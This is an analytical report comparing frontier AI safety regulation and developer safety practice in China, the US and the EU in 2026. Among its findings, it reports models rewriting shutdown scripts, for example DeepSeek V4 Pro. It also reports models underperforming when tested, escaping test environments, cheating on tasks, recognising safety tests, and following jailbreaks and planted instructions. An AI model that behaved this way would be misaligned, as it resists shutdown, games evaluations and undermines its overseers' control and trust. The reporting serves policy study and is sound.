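In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) attacks what she calls America's favourite "but-China" argument, that the US can't slow down because China won't. She sees Chinese companies beginning to take safety more seriously, with more outside testing and published results. She also thinks the Communist Party's obsession with control gives it a reason to restrain AI that might escape human control, even though its officials dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

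Neither writer shows that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones. Thorbecke herself cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, apparently Chinese ones, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't credit work they can't see. Carr relies partly on a government framework, published in September 2026, that covers loss of control. The framework sounds more like guidance than law, since the Carnegie Endowment, which Carr quotes, describes it as a way to advance safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions".

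Strict rules may also target the wrong things. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a regulator could spend months checking a chatbot's answers on Chinese politics without finding out whether it would help someone make a pathogen. China could therefore regulate chatbots more heavily than the United States and still do less about catastrophic risks.

### Beijing's position

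The Chinese government rejects the idea that it is the reckless competitor and treats American proposals for pacing as a way to hold China back. On September 14, two days after Amodei published his essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in the state-run Global Times). The same newspaper quoted the commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

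The Global Times also gathered academics and analysts to develop the charge of containment. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the paper that AI governance shouldn't become a tool for locking in an existing lead or constraining other countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The charge has some basis in Amodei's own text, where he said democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allowed and asked Washington to withhold chips from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given it more support that spring by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

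A state-run newspaper is poor evidence about the state's conduct, however, and it had a strong incentive to find experts who agreed with the ministries. Chinese leaders use competitive language too. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and says Beijing has its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice, trimming rules that might slow companies down while keeping political controls. This doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was writing about a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance. A government can want to lead an important industry without believing that the winner takes everything. But American officials aren't inventing the rivalry. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society strikes a better balance in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition is real while warning that a strategy based on the race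 story could be far worse than the threat.

### How a false belief can still move rivals

Suppose states A and B both require three months of safety testing. Each can see when the other's companies release models, but not how they test them. A company in B releases two models in quick succession because it has bought more chips, and A's government wrongly concludes that B has dropped its tests. A cuts its own requirement to one month. B's government had no plans to change anything, but it sees that A has become less careful and cuts its requirement too. A's officials then feel that they were right all along.

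A security dilemma can arise even if neither state is laxer at the start, because it needs only uncertainty and fear. This is why Abiri thinks competitive rhetoric can create self-fulfilling cycles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the possibility that China may feel compelled to race if the story that there is a race takes hold. An anecdote offers some support. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the gathering that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

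This mechanism helps the critics explain how talk of a race does damage, but it limits what they can conclude from calling the race a fiction. If Beijing has come to believe the story and loosened its rules in response, it won't tighten them again just because someone exposes the story's origins in American lobbying. A's officials would then face a rival that really was lax, and would need some way to reassure it or check what it was doing.

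The critics also describe the belief that China is lax as both a sincere mistake and a convenient excuse, and these claims are in tension. If officials sincerely hold the belief, better information might change their policy. If it is only an excuse, it isn't causing the policy, and a company that loses one argument against regulation will find another. President Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI looks more like the second case, because his party had promised the repeal before R1 came out. The excuse also doesn't always work. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand", but Congress didn't enact the ban.

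### What would change each side's mind

Those who blame the fear should change their minds if Chinese developers turned out to be gaining months by skipping tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly if American developers learned of this and dropped similar tests in response. A Chinese state project that pooled the country's computing power to build AGI would also undermine Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is a fiction, though he could still ask whether American rhetoric had provoked it.

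The case for blaming the laxer rival would be weaker if outside inspectors found that Chinese companies tested their models as carefully as American ones, or if skipping the tests saved only a few days. It would also be weaker if American companies were just as hasty in periods when China was far behind. A Chinese offer to accept limits that outsiders could check would test Bessent's stated reason for refusing a pause.

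## Which AI safety rules bind developers in China, the United States and Europe

A company must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public in China. In California, a company doesn't need permission, but a large developer must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and can be fined for breaking it. In the European Union, a company that sells one of the largest models must identify and reduce the risks of the model causing large-scale harm, and regulators can demand that the company withdraw it. These rules target different dangers, so a developer can face strict rules on one risk and almost none on another.

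The table compares the rules as of December 2026. The United States has two columns because Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The states have written the statutes, while the federal government uses executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies.

| | China | US states | US federal government | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Security assessment and registration of services for the mainland public | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | No legal duty; up to 30 days' government access to some closed models, officially voluntary | Risk assessment, testing and mitigation for the largest models |
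| **Risks covered** | Mainly political and illegal content, discrimination and privacy | Mass casualties or very costly damage from weapons, hacking or uncontrolled AI | Hacking | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation |
| **Who checks** | The Cyberspace Administration | State agencies and attorneys general; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The National Security Agency and other agencies | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
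| **Penalty** | Suspension of the service; fines | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York | None in the executive order, but the government has used export controls | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal |
| **What the public sees** | A register of services and labels on AI-made content | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Very little | A summary of training data, and some summaries of safety documents |

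### China's binding rules

Chinese regulators tend to write a separate rule for each new technology, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The first relevant rule, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. It requires services that could sway public opinion to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The generative AI measures of August 2023 added a security assessment for the same kind of service.

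A company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's local office, which can run its own tests before the service joins the national register. The technical standard for these tests lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The list does not include helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

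The James Madison Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that registration has turned into a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI products. That fairly describes the rules for public chatbots, since a company that fails registration can't launch one. But the 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company uses only for research or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They regulate a service when it reaches Chinese users, which makes sense if the main worry is what those users will read.

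Other binding rules in China apply after launch. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data. Since November 2025, companies that run networks must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. This requirement covers events such as breaches and outages, so a company that caught its model deceiving testers would not obviously have anything to report. According to Legal 500, China introduced or implemented rules on AI agents and human-like companion services in 2026, and enforcement agencies have moved from writing rules to active supervision.

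The 2023 measures rely on older laws for most of their penalties. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. Suspension threatens a large company more than a fine does. The public can look up which services have registered, but not how they scored.

### China's guidance on catastrophic risks

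Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic risks, mostly in documents that don't legally bind developers. The fullest is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote under the CAC's guidance. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the framework's release on September 14.

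The framework treats loss of control as a present concern. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that the speed and direction of this process might exceed what humans can foresee and control. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The last description fits what OpenAI's agents did in July. The framework also acknowledges that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer can't then repair every copy. This is notable because Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models.

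One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. It calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. But the same passage makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. "Safety" therefore covers more in this framework than in most Western laws on frontier models.

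These concerns predate the third version. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second version showed growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual attention to information content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The framework could also gain legal weight indirectly, because TC260 wrote the standard that companies must meet to register a chatbot, and a future standard could make some of the framework's advice a condition of launch.

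The committee is preparing to write more standards. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported that TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Zhou told members to anticipate frontier risks, but the committee's priorities for the year were more immediate, including agent safety, data protection and services that imitate people. In February, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed testing institute, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own safety benchmark. The academy's plans for the first half of the year covered only some of the new tests, and it has usually published results without naming the companies.

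The Chinese government's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026, shows how much the government relies on guidance. The industry ministry warned of security flaws in February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the agent safely. This guidance reached a very large audience and may have changed what companies did, since a Chinese cloud provider has good reason to listen to the security ministry, but companies and users could still decide whether to follow it.

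Two other instruments fall between guidance and binding law. The national emergency plan, which the government revised in February 2025, names AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for, but it places duties only on government bodies and doesn't specify when a developer must stop training. China has also announced a law covering AI's full life cycle, which could apply to development as well as public services. In the spring of 2026, AI Safety in China said it was unclear whether or when a comprehensive AI law would appear. A draft by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences shows what one might contain. It would require developers to monitor and assess their models for "extreme safety risks" and to take technical measures against a catastrophe caused by loss of control. The draft isn't binding, but if the final law includes such a duty, China's position on catastrophic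 risk will change considerably.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American statute written for frontier models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

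A large developer must publish a framework for handling these risks and then follow it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. These summaries matter because a laboratory may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside can. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) adds that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

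The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. It doesn't specify how many tests to run or which results require a developer to hold back a model, so a company can limit what it must do under the framework by promising little. Officials can't block a release either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a serious weakness, because a company's own staff are often the only people who know whether it ran a test properly. The law does at least protect whistleblowers.

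New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version moved closer to California's law but gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Those rules could add detail that California's statute lacks. Developers in New York must report a safety incident within 72 hours. They may redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security, but according to Wiley they must justify the redactions and keep records. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, whereas the final law sends developers' reports to the new office.

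Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028, rather than leaving them to check themselves. No other state requires this. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. Until the first audits, outsiders must mostly take a developer's word that it has kept its promises.

### How Washington took control of releases

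On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

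Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it led to the public, not only foreigners, losing access to both models. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare.

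The reason for the withdrawal is still unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says an Amazon report of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) apparently prompted it. No formal test or agreed threshold was involved. Transformer calls the result the worst kind of licensing system because it is arbitrary and comes after customers have started to rely on a model. It also notes that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes it hard to tell whether the withdrawal was a safety measure or a punishment.

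Export controls let the administration make licensing mandatory, which the executive order could not do. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a new act of Congress or an existing law to rely on, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. The export control laws already existed, though Congress didn't write them to regulate which AI models Americans can use.

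On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The wider launch came only after the administration gave what Axios called the "green light" on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, focuses on these events and argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because any developer that declines now knows what the government can do. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, but *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report, also cites two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could have early access.

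Conner's argument is stronger, at least for the leading companies. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), industry executives say that skipping the review would be risky. According to the same report, the framework that officials finished in early August requires government testing only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempts American open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

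The framework remains secret. In a letter of September 9, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish it, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes this licensing system hard to compare with a statute, because it may set strict requirements on hacking or consist of only a few phone calls. A new president could also drop it without a vote in Congress.

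### The White House Accord

The federal government's only agreement on a wider set of risks is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

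- controls on each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This list is broader than the executive order's, and it applies during training as well as before release. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will become law later.

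The accord had no deadlines until December. By the end of that month, each company is supposed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone outside it has examined a model.

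### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. A Chinese or American company that puts a model on the European market has the same duties as a European one such as Mistral. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, though open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models, including open-weight ones, must test them (in part by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

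The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. It must then give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report explaining why a new model meets that standard, normally before putting it on the market. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators.

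Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that stays out still has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. Signatories set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, as they do in California, but in Europe a regulator can question the thresholds, examine the model and demand changes.

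The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines until August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. The rules are therefore still strict mostly on paper. News about the EU "delaying the AI Act" usually concerns other provisions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal didn't postpone the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

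### Which rules are stricter on which risks

China has by far the strictest rules on political content. Neither the EU nor any American state makes a company prove before launch that its chatbot gives acceptable political answers. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", but this is far less restrictive than a national register of permitted chatbots.

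The EU has the strongest binding rules on biological weapons, because it requires developers to reduce the risk as well as describe it. California's are the next strongest. The US federal review concentrates on hacking, so federal coverage of biological risk is mainly in the voluntary accord. China's rules on illegal content might cover a chatbot that gives instructions for an attack, but its registration standard doesn't call for the specialised tests that would show how much a model could help a competent biologist carry one out.

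The order is similar for loss of control, although TC260's framework describes models resisting shutdown and deceiving their testers more concretely than California's statute does. Someone comparing only what governments have written could conclude that Beijing takes the problem more seriously than Washington, while a comparison of only what developers must do would lead them to conclude that California takes it more seriously than Beijing. Both readings are accurate, which partly explains why people who argue about Chinese AI safety so often talk past one another.

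The United States has taken the most forceful action over hacking, at least against closed models. It removed two leading models from the market and delayed a third, which is a far greater burden than a transparency report. Yet an American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model without going through the federal review. The EU's rules would cover that model if it reached the European market.

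Incident reporting rules are harder to compare because their deadlines cover different kinds of incidents. China's four-hour deadline applies to serious cybersecurity incidents in general. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline apply to safety incidents involving frontier models, and the EU's Code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. A stolen model might trigger all of these rules, while a model that tried to deceive its developers in a laboratory might trigger only some of the Western ones.

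All three systems are weakest on models that developers use only internally. California's regular summaries give officials some information about these models. The EU's Code calls on developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the Act's duties depend on putting a model on the European market, so it is less certain that they cover purely internal use. China's generative AI measures exempt internal research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for months under rules designed mainly for products.

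China's binding rules on catastrophic risks are therefore laxer than those of the EU or California. The case that China is laxer than the US federal government is weaker, because the federal government has no statute on those risks either and its secret review leaves out most of them. How strictly a state regulates catastrophic risks is also a poor guide to how long its developers must wait to release a model. A Chinese company may spend weeks getting a chatbot's political answers approved, while a Californian company can publish its safety report and release the model on the same day.

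## How Chinese and Western developers compare in safety practice

Laws in China and the United States leave most decisions about catastrophic risks to the companies, so a developer can be careful even where the rules are weak. A Chinese company may test its models for dangers that its regulator ignores, and an American one may publish a plan that commits it to very little. Researchers have compared the companies by grading what they publish and testing their models. Three American developers ranked well ahead of every Chinese one, but another American developer ranked behind two Chinese ones.

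### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent each company a survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

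Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

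The table gives the overall scores and the grades for three of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities. "Safety frameworks" covers each developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. "Current harms" covers the models' results on safety benchmarks and the developer's record with products already in use.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
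|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is two points. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI. Mistral, whose home market has the strictest law on catastrophic risks, scored lowest. When the institute collected its evidence, the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking that law.

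A simple average may understate the difference that matters to the race, because it gives xAI the same weight as Anthropic. The three leading American companies average 2.32, 1.6 points above the Chinese average. The index also omits the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot, the latter of which makes the leading Chinese open-weight model. The institute chose the nine companies partly by their place on a public leaderboard in April 2026.

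The gap between the countries varies widely by area. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. The countries are nearly level on current harms, where the letter grades convert to averages of about 1.5 for the American companies and about 1.4 for the Chinese ones. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected, and they gave xAI a failing grade after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

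The Chinese companies therefore did worst when reviewers looked for evidence of testing, and about as well as the American companies when reviewers looked at products. The Chinese companies may skip the tests, or run them and publish nothing.

Even the leaders have large gaps in their practice, and the best overall grade in the index was a C+. According to the index, no company ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had independent reviewers check its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time. Four of the American companies have weakened earlier promises to pause.

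### What companies publish

Thorbecke's figure of 3.6% for published safety reports comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the firm examined 857 models, all from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

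SemiAnalysis found safety test results for the specific model in 31 of the releases, but only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had them at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no results for that particular model. The launch figure is more worrying because a later report can't help customers decide whether to use a model, and it can't undo the release of an open-weight model.

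The 3.6% figure is weaker evidence of poor safety practice than it looks. The nine companies released about 95 models each in less than six years, and most can't have been near the frontier. A developer that published a thorough report on its best model and nothing on 20 smaller versions would have a rate of under 5%. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show how much more American companies publish.

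Safety frameworks allow a fairer comparison, since each company needs only one. In June 2026, all five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework, while none of the three Chinese companies had, nor had Mistral. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of what developers disclose about AI agents, similarly found that only one of five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, though that sample is tiny. But a published framework doesn't guarantee much. The institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, because no one at the company has a defined authority to act when a model crosses one.

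In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, set up safety teams and be more open about their work. Western companies had made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul that May, and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

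Z.ai has less excuse than the other Chinese companies because it signed the Seoul commitments, which called for each signer to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen months later, Z.ai still had none. The French company Mistral also signed and missed the deadline, so the failure wasn't limited to China.

Some careful companies also fail to submit information to outside assessors. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers had to compile reports for six others. Those six included Alibaba and DeepSeek, but also Anthropic, which came first in the Future of Life Institute's index. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while xAI did not.

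### How the models behave

Outsiders can test a model without relying on what its developer discloses. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

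CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls against China, so it isn't a neutral judge. But a slightly unfair choice of questions couldn't produce a gap as wide as the one between 94% and 8%. The evaluation's age is the more serious limitation, because R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and DeepSeek has replaced it several times since.

Chinese testers have found problems as well. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. Jeffrey Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI, 2026) describes these as tests of coding models. CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In separate tests, it found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when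 testers tried to provoke such output.

CAICT is state-backed and has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models, so these results are credible. They are much less useful for comparing countries, because CAICT tested no American models. It also leaves most results anonymous, so a customer can't avoid the two high-risk models.

Gray Swan, an American security startup, measured a different kind of misbehaviour in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026, which recorded how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The two models that cheated most were also American. xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models differed by more than 50 points, so a customer who judged a model by its developer,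 or by its developer's country, could have been badly misled.

Cheating and weakness to jailbreaks are separate faults. A jailbreak shows what a hostile user can make a model do, whereas cheating happens when the user wants honest work. Good results on one don't imply good results on the other, so Gray Swan's figures don't cancel out CAISI's.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, almost 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Clement Neo, whose company Neo Research ran the tests,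 thinks the difference is that Western laboratories have invested heavily in research on this problem while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so some of the best American safety scores may deserve at least as much suspicion as the Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This worry is reasonable but applies to any model that can tell when it is being tested.

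### New disclosures in late 2026

Chinese companies have published a good deal since the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June. On November 4, Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model and promised to release within days its weights and system cards (developer reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards). The card ran to 81 pages and included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Chang (2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data used in training to make the model less helpful for attacks. Moonshot had removed similar material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

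Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. A staged release lets a developer stop if early users find a serious problem. Thorbecke also credits Alibaba with adding guardrails to its latest flagship and keeping the more powerful version closed. Alibaba can earn more from a closed model, so keeping it closed is weaker evidence of caution.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro 0813 model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26, covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

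V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and considerably safer than its predecessor. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biological tests, however, it did better than human experts or other human baselines, which suggests it could help people solve laboratory problems they would otherwise struggle with.

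The model's defences were weaker. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's guardrails, which screen requests and answers on its own service, recovered 18 to 47 points. In the shutdown tests, the model without guardrails rewrote the script that would have turned it off. It did this in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% when the guardrails were on. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

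The difference between the guarded and unguarded results matters more for DeepSeek than it would for OpenAI. Anyone who downloads V4 Pro runs it without DeepSeek's guardrails, so the worse figures will apply to many of its users. If the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, Concordia AI published its assessment more than three months after the release, too late to affect it.

A week later, DeepSeek published a policy that could affect its next releases. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it works. DeepSeek will test every model it intends to publish without guardrails, in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each area:

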